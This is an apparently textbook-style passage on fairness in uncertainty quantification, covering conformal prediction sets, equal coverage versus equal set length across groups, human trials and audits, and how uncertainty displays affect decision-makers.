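*Conformal prediction* builds sets that reach a coverage chosen in advance, such as 90%. A common version, *split* conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier, and keep some labelled cases out of the training data for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means that the truth looked unlikely.
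3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way, and list each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration cases, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If a new case comes from the same population, its true label's score is equally likely to land in any of 20 positions among the other 19, so it falls at or below the threshold 18 times in 20. This holds for any classifier, though a poor one needs larger sets.

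The 90% is an average over everyone, so coverage can differ between groups. Suppose a hospital's model chooses between five diagnoses. The calibration cases include 19 patients from an easy group, with scores from 0.02 to 0.38 in steps of 0.02, and 19 from a hard group, with scores from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If the hospital pools all 38 scores, the threshold is the 36th-lowest score, 0.85, because 0.9 × 39 = 35.1, which rounds up to 36. If it calibrates each group separately, the threshold is 0.36 for the easy group and 0.90 for the hard group.

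With a threshold of 0.85, the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. With the separate thresholds, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 64% in the easy group but only 10% in the hard group. For example, the model might give the five diagnoses probabilities of 80%, 16%, 2%, 1% and 1% for a patient in the easy group, and 55%, 20%, 12%, 8% and 5% for a patient in the hard group.

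| | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, easy group | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Coverage, hard group | 85% | 90% |
| Diagnoses listed for the easy-group patient | 2 | 1 |
| Diagnoses listed for the hard-group patient | 2 | 3 |

Equalising coverage makes prediction sets smaller for the group that is easier to predict and larger for the harder one. The doctor gets one answer for a patient in the first group and three possible answers for a patient in the second.

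Separate thresholds also rely on fewer cases, so the coverage a hospital gets depends more on which patients happen to be in its calibration data. The standard deviation of coverage around the target is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 patients, compared with 1.7 points with 300. A small group can therefore miss the target by a wide margin even when the hospital calibrates it separately.

### The case for equal coverage

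In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020) proposed equal coverage as a way to support equitable treatment. They argue that decision-makers need to know how uncertain a recommendation is, and that this information should be equally reliable for every protected group. In the example, if the hospital used the pooled threshold, a doctor told that the sets are right 90% of the time would be misled about the hard group. Equal coverage prevents this, much as within-group calibration does for probabilities.

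They treated equal coverage as only part of fairness. Their work mostly concerns *prediction intervals*, which are ranges for a numerical outcome. An earlier version, *With Malice Towards None* (2019), suggests that intervals with both equal coverage and equal length could mark truly fair treatment, and that users should collect more data when the lengths differ. But more cases won't help if one group's intervals are long because its features are noisier, as in the earlier exam score example.

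Groups can have equal overall coverage but unequal coverage for people with a particular outcome. In the bank's earlier table, 32 of group B's 100 applicants would repay. If the sets contain the true outcome for all 68 who would default but only 22 of the 32 who would repay, coverage is exactly 90% for the group but only 69% for those who would repay, ten of whom get a set containing only "default". *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) instead requires equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome, and shows that this standard is generally incompatible with equal overall coverage.

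Choosing the groups is also difficult because, as with multicalibration, checking each characteristic alone can miss a problem in combinations of them. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a method that searches for the subgroups with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum size, and calibrates on them separately. It then combines the resulting sets with the pooled set, so nobody's set becomes shorter. In the hospital example, the combined sets would give two diagnoses for the easy-group patient and three for the hard-group patient. The difference is smaller than with separate thresholds, but only because the easy-group patient no longer gets a single diagnosis.

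### Trials with 600 people

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage leads to equally good decisions. They ran preregistered randomised trials on three tasks:

- *Photographs*: choose one of 20 occupations after seeing a picture of a person for one second. The groups are the person's apparent age: younger, middle, older or unknown.
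- *Biographies*: choose one of 10 occupations after reading a short text about a man or a woman.
- *Emotions*: choose one of eight emotions after hearing a recording of a male or female actor.

They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each task, and assigned 50 of each 200 to each of four arms. One arm got no help. The other three saw prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%, built using a pooled threshold, separate thresholds, or *average-k*, a non-conformal method that controls the average set length with one probability cut-off. Participants could still choose a label outside the set. Each did 20 practice items and 50 test items, learned the right answer after every item, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

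The researchers used a numerical definition of disparate impact, which is not the legal one:

gain for a group = accuracy with sets − accuracy without help

disparate impact = largest group's gain − smallest group's gain

Here "largest" and "smallest" refer to the gains in accuracy, not the sizes of the groups, and the groups are made up of the people whom participants judged. The definition measures whether sets improve accuracy equally for all groups, not whether decisions are equally accurate afterward. For example, if sets raise accuracy from 80% to 81% for one group and from 60% to 70% for another, disparate impact is 9 points, even though the gap in accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 11.

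The researchers plotted these changes in accuracy but based their formal analysis on *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of a correct answer with and without sets. They adjusted for the difficulty of each item and for repeated answers by the same person. If unaided accuracy is 70%, an odds ratio of 1.37 means sets raise it to about 76%, and a ratio of 0.91 means they lower it to 68%.

| Task | Group | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds | Average-k |
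|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Photographs | Unknown age | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Emotions | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Emotions | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

Prediction sets usually helped participants, but not equally across groups. With separate thresholds, the sets appeared to make participants slightly worse at judging older people, who were also the hardest group for the model. To compare methods, the researchers divided the highest odds ratio in each task by the lowest, so a result of 1 means equal benefit.

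| Task | Method | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in average length | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Pooled | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
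| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Emotions | Pooled | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Emotions | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |
| Emotions | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal than a pooled threshold did, but made the benefits less equal. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sets. They had found in earlier work that people are most accurate when a set contains a single label, and separate thresholds give more single-label sets to the group that the model already handles well. They therefore recommend equalising the average length of the sets, or the share of sets with one label, instead of coverage.

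The size of the effect is less clear. Only about 160 of the 2,500 answers in each photograph arm concerned older people, and the apparent harm to them was not statistically significant. The ratio of benefits cannot fall below 1, so chance variation pushes it upwards, especially with four groups. The researchers give no significance test for the difference between pooled and separate thresholds. If the choice of threshold made no difference, separate thresholds would still look worse in all three tasks one time in eight. But the researchers predicted this result before running the trials, and the lengths of the sets are a plausible reason for it.

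Set length does not fully explain the unequal benefits. On the biographies, average-k gave men and women sets of almost exactly the same average length, yet its benefits were as unequal as those of separate thresholds. On the photographs, its set lengths differed more between groups than those of the pooled threshold, but its benefits were more equal. So the trials are stronger evidence against relying on equal coverage than for relying on equal length.

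### Grouping labels instead of people

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, looked for a method that keeps the lengths similar. The team includes two of the researchers who ran the trials. They favour *label-clustered* conformal prediction, which sets thresholds for groups of labels:

1. Use 30% of the calibration cases to see how high the scores usually are for each true label.
2. Put labels with similar scores in the same cluster.
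3. Use the other 70% to calculate a threshold for each cluster.
4. For a new person, list each label whose score is at or below the threshold for that label's cluster.

If salespeople are harder to recognise than gymnasts, the label "salesperson" gets a looser threshold and appears in more sets, regardless of the age of the person in the photograph.

Liu and colleagues proved that the gap in average length between two demographic groups can't exceed the sum of three parts:

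gap in length ≤ spread within clusters + spread between clusters + difference within labels

The *spread within clusters* is the largest difference in average length between labels in the same cluster. The *spread between clusters* is the difference in average length between the clusters with the longest and shortest sets. Both are calculated within one demographic group. The *difference within labels* compares the two groups' sets for people with the same true label, then averages over the labels.

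Suppose prediction sets average 1.5 labels for gymnasts and 3 for salespeople, regardless of age, so the difference between age groups within each label is zero. If 80% of younger people are gymnasts and 80% of older people are salespeople, sets average 1.8 labels for younger people and 2.7 for older people, a gap of 0.9. If both labels are in one cluster, the spread in average set size is 1.5 within the cluster and zero between clusters. If each label has its own cluster, the spread is zero within clusters and 1.5 between them. The limit on the gap is therefore 1.5 in both cases. Clustering narrows the gap only if the new thresholds bring the average set sizes for gymnasts and salespeople closer together.

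The inequality therefore shows where a gap can come from, but doesn't prove that clustering will reduce it; the evidence for that is experimental. Liu and colleagues averaged over ten random splits of the biographies and emotions data and found the smallest gap with two clusters. With more clusters, each threshold had fewer calibration cases, and the gap grew again.

### Language models in place of people

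Liu and colleagues gave the prediction sets to language models so that they could compare more methods than they could afford to test on people. They used the three tasks from the human trials and added a fourth. In the fourth task, the model chooses one of ten income brackets, and the groups are five racial categories. The language models' 60,000 answers on the biographies task cost $0.82, while 30,000 answers in the human trials cost about £1,500.

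The next table shows, as a percentage, how much more the most-helped group benefited than the least-helped group (the earlier ratio of benefits minus 1).

| Task | People, pooled | People, separate | Models, pooled | Models, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Emotions | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The models reproduced the order of the two methods but not the size of the difference, and the order depends on a choice in the analysis. Language models choose from the set more often than people do, so Liu and colleagues adjusted for how often each model did so. They made no such adjustment when analyzing the human trials. Without the adjustment, the models' results on the biographies were reversed, with 27% for the pooled threshold and 10% for separate thresholds. The adjustment may be sensible, but Liu and colleagues chose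 it partly to reproduce the pattern in the trials, so the agreement on this task is not independent confirmation.

With the adjustment, the difference on the biographies is too small to be meaningful. Liu and colleagues resampled the answers 1,000 times and got averages of 9.0% and 9.7%, but their standard errors imply that a single resample typically differed from its average by about 7 points. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.2-3B gave 50% and 66%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which model stands in for people.

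Another limit is that some of the models had little skill of their own. Without sets, the model for emotions was right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A decision-maker who knows nothing and guesses from the set will do better with shorter sets, so a link between set length and benefit is almost guaranteed. The link may be weaker for a doctor, who may be able to rule out two of three diagnoses by examining the patient.

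Liu and colleagues accept that language models can't replace trials with people, but recommend using the models to decide which methods to test. Their comparison also included backward conformal prediction, which limits the length of each set and lets the coverage vary. They set it up so that the lengths were nearly equal across groups.

| Task | Pooled | Separate | Label-clustered | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
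| Photographs | 9.0% | 37.7% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Biographies | 6.9% | 8.1% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Emotions | 10.5% | 79.2% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| Incomes | 19.4% | 17.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |

Label-clustered sets gave more equal benefits than the pooled threshold on the biographies and incomes, but not on the photographs or emotions. Which of the two was fairer on the photographs depends on the definition of fairness. Label-clustered sets gave less equal benefits than pooled sets, but left a smaller gap in accuracy between age groups (14.5 points compared with 16.3). Backward sets helped less overall, raising accuracy on the photographs from 74.0% to 75.5%, while label-clustered sets raised it to 78.8%.

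The income task is an exception to the general pattern. Separate thresholds gave a much larger gap in set length than the pooled threshold, 1.08 labels against 0.26, but slightly more equal benefits. They didn't equalise coverage in the test data, and their sets were too long to improve accuracy much. Liu and colleagues report that smaller gaps in length went with more equal benefits on all four tasks, but in their published figures for the income task, the correlation between the two across the five methods is only about 0.03.

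### Is equal length a sound standard?

A developer can always equalise the lengths of prediction sets by making the shorter sets longer and less useful. In the hospital example with separate thresholds, adding two unlikely diagnoses to the easy-group patient's set would give both patients sets of three. This would make the doctor's choice harder for that patient without helping the doctor with the other. A comparison of lengths should therefore be reported with a measure of how much the sets improve decisions in each group.

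Sets of equal length can also be wrong more often for one group. In the hospital example, the pooled threshold gave both patients two diagnoses, but coverage was almost 100% for the easy group and 85% for the hard group. Liu and colleagues measured a similar gap on the photographs, where pooled sets contained the right occupation for 95% of younger people and 85% of older people. A user who trusts the advertised 90% would be overconfident in the sets for older people, even if the sets improved decisions equally for both groups.

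Two groups can also have the same average set length but different mixes of lengths. One group's sets might all contain two labels, while half of the other's contain one and half contain three. Participants in the earlier research did best with single-label sets, so the two groups might not benefit equally. Comparing the share of single-label sets would reveal the difference, but a developer can equalise that share, just as they can equalise average lengths, by adding labels to one group's sets.

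If one group's cases are harder, its sets must be longer than the other group's to reach the same coverage, unless the developer deliberately makes the other group's sets worse. Better features for the group with harder cases could improve both coverage and length, which is close to what Romano and colleagues originally recommended. Until the developer has such features, the choice between the two standards depends on how people will use the sets.

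### An audit of 900 models

Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) studied how coverage differs between groups in a realistic task, predicting long-term unemployment, in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*. Some employment offices use such predictions to decide which job seekers get support. The researchers used German social-security records to predict whether a period of unemployment would last more than a year. They trained models on data up to 2014, calibrated them on 86,692 cases from 2015 and tested them on 89,710 from 2016.

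As the earlier section on chance explained, many reasonable models are possible for such a task, so they built 900. They combined three sizes of training set, three training periods, five choices of which personal features to leave out, two choices about whether to train on non-Germans, two ways of scaling the features, and five types of model. Each model used one pooled threshold with a target coverage of 90%.

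| Group | Median coverage across the 900 models |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.2% |
| Women | 91.0% |
| Non-Germans | 91.1% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.6% |

An auditor who checked sex and nationality separately would have found nothing wrong, because coverage was below the target for non-German women and above it for non-German men, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. At median coverage, the prediction sets left out the true outcome for 11.4% of non-German women and 7.3% of non-German men. Coverage also varied much more between models for non-Germans than for everyone together, so an auditor who checked only one model could have found a much larger gap or none.

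The average set contained between 1.11 and 1.33 labels, so between 11% and 33% of the sets contained both possible outcomes. The type of model accounted for 31% of the variation in average set size, feature scaling for 19%, the size of the training set for 18%, and the combination of model type and scaling for another 17%. Repeating the analysis five times with different random seeds gave similar results.

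The choices that made sets shorter did not always work well for non-German women. The next table gives each choice's estimated effect relative to a standard logistic regression trained on 1,000 cases with scaled features.

| Choice | Change in average length | Change in coverage of non-German women |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.051 labels | −2.0 points |
| Random forest | −0.043 labels | −1.9 points |
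| Elastic net (a constrained linear model) | +0.027 labels | +1.6 points |
| Features not scaled | +0.047 labels | +2.8 points |
| 25,000 training cases | −0.051 labels | +0.1 points |
| No non-Germans in the training data | +0.005 labels | +0.1 points |

A developer who looked only for short sets would favour the two tree-based models, which most often left out the true outcome for non-German women. More training data shortened the sets without lowering coverage for these women. Removing all non-Germans from the training data barely changed coverage for non-German women. Ceccon and colleagues had found a similar result for error rates when they removed whole groups. These are average effects from a simple additive model that explained 62% of the variation in coverage. The best choices could differ in another country or task.

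Broden and colleagues recommend equal coverage across groups if the system decides most cases automatically, and similar set lengths if caseworkers decide most cases. They base the second recommendation on the results that Cresswell and colleagues reported.

There is an arithmetic argument for equal coverage when decisions are automated. With two possible outcomes, a set that contains both can't be wrong, so every error is in a single-label set. Suppose the office automates the single-label cases and sends the rest to caseworkers, and a tenth of the sets in each group contain both outcomes. At the median coverage, about 13% of the automated decisions about non-German women would be wrong (11.4/90), compared with 8% for non-German men (7.3/90). The office would also need to know which type of error these were, because someone wrongly predicted to have a short period of unemployment could lose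 support.

The recommendation for caseworkers rests on weaker evidence. Broden and colleagues worry that caseworkers might become more sceptical of people with long sets and deny them opportunities. Participants in the trials only named occupations and emotions, so they could not deny anyone an opportunity or question a job seeker. Broden and colleagues recommend field experiments before any office adopts such a system. These would show whether caseworkers respond to an ambiguous set by asking more questions or by refusing help.

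## What happens when people are shown the uncertainty?

A system can tell a decision-maker that a model is unsure by showing a prediction set, a probability, a chart or a warning. A loan officer, for example, then has to read the display, decide how far to rely on it, and approve or refuse the loan. Differences between groups can arise at any of these steps, even if the model's estimates are accurate for everyone.

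### One prediction in five formats

The two loan applicants at the start had the same average score, 60%, but the bank's five models agreed about only one of them. The table shows both predictions in five common formats.

| Format | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal category | "Likely to repay" | "Likely to repay" |
| Frequency | "60 out of 100 people like this would repay" | "60 out of 100 people like this would repay" |
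| Icon array | 100 small figures, 60 of them coloured | 100 small figures, 60 of them coloured |
| Interval | 60%, with no spread | 60%, with estimates from 20% to 100% |
| Quantile dot plot | Five dots stacked at 60% | One dot each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% |

In a quantile dot plot, each dot stands for an equal share of a distribution, here one model. Only the interval and the dot plot show that the models disagree. The frequency is the most misleading of the other three, because it sounds like a record of 100 similar customers whom the bank may never have had. If the models disagree mostly about group B, an officer who sees only words, frequencies or icons won't know that the bank lacks data on that group.

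According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most clinical systems merge aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into a single confidence score, so doctors can mistake a gap in the model's training (epistemic) for a medically ambiguous case (aleatoric). They may then accept the risk when they should consult a specialist.

Bhatt and colleagues compare the formats in their review. Words take the least effort to understand, but people interpret them differently. Icon arrays show both parts of a ratio. In one study they cite, people estimated probabilities more accurately from quantile dot plots than from smooth curves. Intervals are compact, but an unlabelled error bar could represent any of several statistics.

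The width of an interval can also affect whether people rely on the model. In the review's breast-cancer example, 95% intervals for the stage of the disease are so wide that many healthy patients' intervals include early cancer, so doctors may always override the model. The review suggests that an interval covering the middle half of the distribution might work better. If one group's intervals are wider because its tests are noisier, doctors might override the model mainly for that group.

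### How people misread probabilities

Many people struggle with simple statements about risk. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in Germany and the United States in which 20% of participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk, and almost 30% could not do so for 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If patients in one group have had less mathematical education, the same leaflet will inform them less well than other patients, however good the model is.

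Describing probabilities in words avoids the arithmetic, but people can misread the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, yet members of the public took it to mean about 60%. If a bank used the phrase in the panel's sense, its officers could treat an applicant with a predicted probability of 95% like one with 60%. Printing the number beside the word reduces this risk.

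*Denominator neglect* means paying too much attention to the top number of a ratio. Some people judge 10/13 to be larger than 9/11, although the first is 77% and the second 82%. This can mislead someone reading a fairness audit, because groups usually differ in size. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 30 of 200 good borrowers in group A and 8 of 40 in group B. Group A's number looks worse, but its rate is 15% and group B's is 20%. Giving both rates as a number out of 100 prevents this mistake.

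People also tend to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. Suppose an officer effectively takes the square root of the odds. A 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A 60% chance falls only to about 55%. The officer therefore most underestimates the applicants with high predicted chances, so a group with many such applicants loses part of its advantage.

*Framing* is the effect of describing the same fact positively or negatively. For example, people prefer a treatment with an 80% chance of survival to one with a 20% chance of death. If a screen states only the probability of the predicted outcome, the frame changes at the cut-off. An applicant with a score of 51% is "51% likely to repay", while one with a score of 49% is "51% likely to default", so two nearly identical people seem very different. Bhatt and colleagues recommend always stating both outcomes.

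### Charts that make a group look uniform

Uncertainty displays can also affect what people believe about a whole group. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, showed online participants charts of differences between groups in outcomes such as wages, literacy and life expectancy. Participants then rated explanations for the differences from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The charts supported neither the personal explanations, such as one group working harder, nor the external ones, such as one group working in more expensive restaurants.

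| Comparison | Participants | Extra agreement with personal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bars showing averages, against dots for individuals | 329 | 7.1 points |
| Averages alone, against averages with prediction intervals | 434 in three arms | 7.3 points |
| Confidence intervals, against prediction intervals | 281 | 5.1 points |

A *confidence interval* shows how precisely we know an average, while a *prediction interval* shows how much individuals vary. Suppose a researcher tests 400 people in each of two groups, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1 point either side of each average, and the 95% prediction intervals about 20. If the averages are 5 points apart, the confidence intervals are separate but the prediction intervals mostly overlap. A reader who mistakes the confidence intervals for the range of individual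 scores will conclude that nearly everyone in one group does better than everyone in the other.

The effects are small, about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The evidence is weakest for confidence intervals, because the chart's effect on personal explanations did not differ significantly from its effect on external ones. The experiments also measured opinions, not decisions about individuals. Still, their results complicate the advice to report group gaps with confidence intervals. An auditor needs those intervals to judge whether a gap is real, but should also show how much individuals vary within each group.

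### Do people rely on a model more when it is confident?

People usually rely on a model's stated confidence, whether or not the model is right. In a loan task described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), high confidence made participants rely on the model more, even when its suggestion was wrong. When confidence was low, they paid more attention to the applicant's details and too often rejected correct suggestions.

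A model's stated certainty can also change how confident people are in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people rated this confidence on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI system was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not (partial eta squared 0.12, a moderate effect). Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.1 points. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty changed neither participants' confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system.

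Showing people a model's confidence can change which advice they accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but not the quality of their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the model. It also summarises work in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which AI assistance with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than assistance without them. In its own question-answering experiment, the model's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and the quality of the explanation mattered more.

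People's confidence in their own answers also affects how much they rely on AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), about 27 participants answered questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer. They were told that the system had been right about 76% of the time, yet they answered only 49.8% of the questions correctly with its help. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. A loan officer who feels more confident judging applicants from one group could therefore reject conflicting advice more often for that group.

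Even an officer who treats both groups alike can widen a gap by distrusting uncertain predictions. In the abstention example, the model gave a score of 60% to 12 of group A's 52 good borrowers and 18 of group B's 33. Suppose the bank displays these scores with a warning, and the officer therefore refuses a quarter of the good borrowers who received them. The share of good borrowers refused rises from 8% to 13% in group A and from 18% to 32% in group B, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18. *Selective friction*, which shows an uncertain prediction with a warning, can therefore have much the same effect as withholding the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction on legal grounds but accept that its effect on decision quality is uncertain.

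### When the reader's own judgment takes over

A warning leaves more of the decision to the reader, which gives prejudice more room to affect it. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), online workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and showing them the defendant's race changed their predictions. The effect appeared among women but not men, and the way the researchers presented a missing photograph also made a difference, so the size of the effect is hard to generalise. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites evidence that Virginia judges using a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

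Human judgment can widen or narrow a gap between groups, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of each. Judges in Kentucky departed from an algorithm's recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. But in Allegheny County, staff who screened child-welfare calls referred Black and white children for investigation at rates that differed by 9%, compared with the 20% gap that the algorithm alone would have produced.

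People who are shown a model's uncertainty may also be least confident about the groups for which the model is most uncertain. *Impact of Diversity in Training Resources on Self-Confidence in Diagnosing Skin Conditions*, an international survey, found that only 5% of clinicians said they were confident in their diagnoses across a range of skin tones. If a model's output is marked as uncertain for a lesion on dark skin, many of the doctors who see it will be unsure too.

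### Do displays change outcomes for different groups?

Only the three prediction-set trials by Cresswell and colleagues appear to have shown people a model's uncertainty and compared the results between demographic groups of the people being judged. No similar comparison seems to exist for probabilities, confidence scores, intervals or charts. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested confidence scores in breast-cancer care, but it reports differences by the clinicians' gender, job and race, not the patients'.

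Five other studies compared outcomes between groups but showed people something other than uncertainty. In the largest, a field experiment at a selective American university, Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two similarly accurate models that scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. When the scores differed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher if officers saw the higher score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effects were also small and not significant within each demographic group the researchers examined.

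The researchers conclude that the choice of model had little effect on officers. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so 0.42 percentage points is a relative increase of about a tenth, and the top of the 95% interval, about 1.1 points, would be an increase of about a quarter. The officers also saw one score without learning that another model disagreed, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated an applicant whose score came with a warning.

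The other field evidence is mixed. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child protection experiment in which staff without the algorithm's information were 60 percentage points more likely to choose a low-risk Black child for investigation than another child at similar risk. Access to the algorithm reduced this gap and may have removed it, but the estimates are imprecise. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that showing judges an AI recommendation made them agree with it more often, especially for white and male arrestees. In a laboratory experiment, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) found that predictions using gender-specific information could reduce the average gap between people's decisions about men and women.

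In the most recent study, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about bias. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's supposed racial bias. The researchers generated the charts at random and made the recommendations equally favourable to every group. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between male and female candidates, and between Black and white candidates.

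| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 24 points | 27 points | 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but participants made different numbers of decisions in different conditions, which could explain the whole pattern. Someone who judges only four men and four women will often do noticeably better on one group by luck. The last column gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy in every condition. The measured gaps are no larger than these averages. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort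 the results, but this calculation suggests that the numbers did distort them. Giving every condition the same number of decisions would have avoided the problem.

Testing whether showing uncertainty affects decisions differently between two demographic groups would require a fairly large trial. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) has a suitable basic design, in which 445 participants got no AI help, a prediction, or a prediction with its uncertainty. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of showing the uncertainty. To measure the difference in that effect between groups to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 1,300 decisions for each combination of group and condition, assuming accuracy of around 70%. They would need more if decisions by the same participant tend to be similar.

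### Do fairness-audit tools show their own uncertainty?

Developers also use visual tools to check a model for unfairness before anyone uses it. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) helps developers find unfairness affecting people with particular combinations of characteristics. The user chooses features, such as race and sex, and measures, such as accuracy or the false positive rate. FairVis then shows a scale for each measure, with a line marking the value for each combination of features. It also clusters similar people automatically and suggests clusters for which the model does badly.

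The lines in FairVis have no intervals around them. The tool lets the user filter out small groups, because a few cases rarely support a conclusion. This keeps the display readable, but it can hide the groups the bank knows least about.

Later tools were designed more to help people find groups. *EARN Fairness* (2024) presents an interface for people without technical training, with bar graphs that highlight the most advantaged and disadvantaged subgroups. Highlighting extremes can mislead people if the groups are small. Suppose a model approves 80% of good borrowers in all 20 subgroups, and the audit includes 25 good borrowers from each. The highest and lowest measured approval rates will typically differ by about 30 percentage points by chance alone.

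In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) built a tool that quickly searches many combinations of features. Three experts they interviewed said it was hard to tell whether differences between subgroups were real. The researchers deliberately treat the task as exploration, not hypothesis testing, so an analyst who finds a worrying gap should check it on new data.

People notice unfairness more easily when a chart includes direct measures of it. In *Help or Hinder?* (2023), which tested charts of combined rankings, participants correctly identified the advantaged groups 84% of the time with fairness measures and 23% without. But a gap that people see in a chart may be due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends showing each subgroup's measured gap with its confidence interval, the number of people, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. If the data are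 inconclusive, the tool should label the group "unresolved" instead of implying that it passed. The auditor can then collect more data or examine how the system makes its decisions.

### What do doctors, patients and reviewers need?

The review by Bhatt and colleagues imagines a breast-cancer model with three kinds of user. A doctor has little time and must decide what to do next, a patient wants to understand a diagnosis, and a member of a review board compares doctors' decisions across hospitals. A sensible first attempt might be:

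| User | Question | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Should I order another test? | The probability, and whether few similar patients or an unreliable test explains the uncertainty |
| Patient | What does this mean for me? | An icon array showing both outcomes, with an explanation of the next step |
| Reviewer | Are some patients getting worse predictions? | Errors and uncertainty for each group, with counts and intervals |

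Designers have to test such guesses. Bhatt and colleagues divide the work into *discovery research*, which finds out what problem users have, and *evaluative research*, which checks whether a design solves it. Discovery research can involve interviews, diaries or watching people at work, and should start before anyone builds the display. Bhatt and colleagues cite a medical tool that performed well in the laboratory, but clinicians rejected it, partly because they saw little need for it.

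Asking users can reveal needs that a designer would miss. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians thought violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution, communicated predictions well, but they also wanted the system to indicate when not to trust it. Some pharmacists in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* found an uncertainty plot hard to read, and one suggested simplifying it for colleagues less comfortable with statistics.

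Patients may need someone to explain the uncertainty more than they need a better chart. The randomised trial *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* gave some surgical patients a structured explanation of what AI information could and couldn't tell them, and who was responsible for interpreting it. They felt much less uncertain about the AI information than patients who received general supportive conversation. Members of the public who advised the researchers said that unexplained uncertainty could cause anxiety. The trial measured how patients felt, so it does not show whether they understood their own risk.

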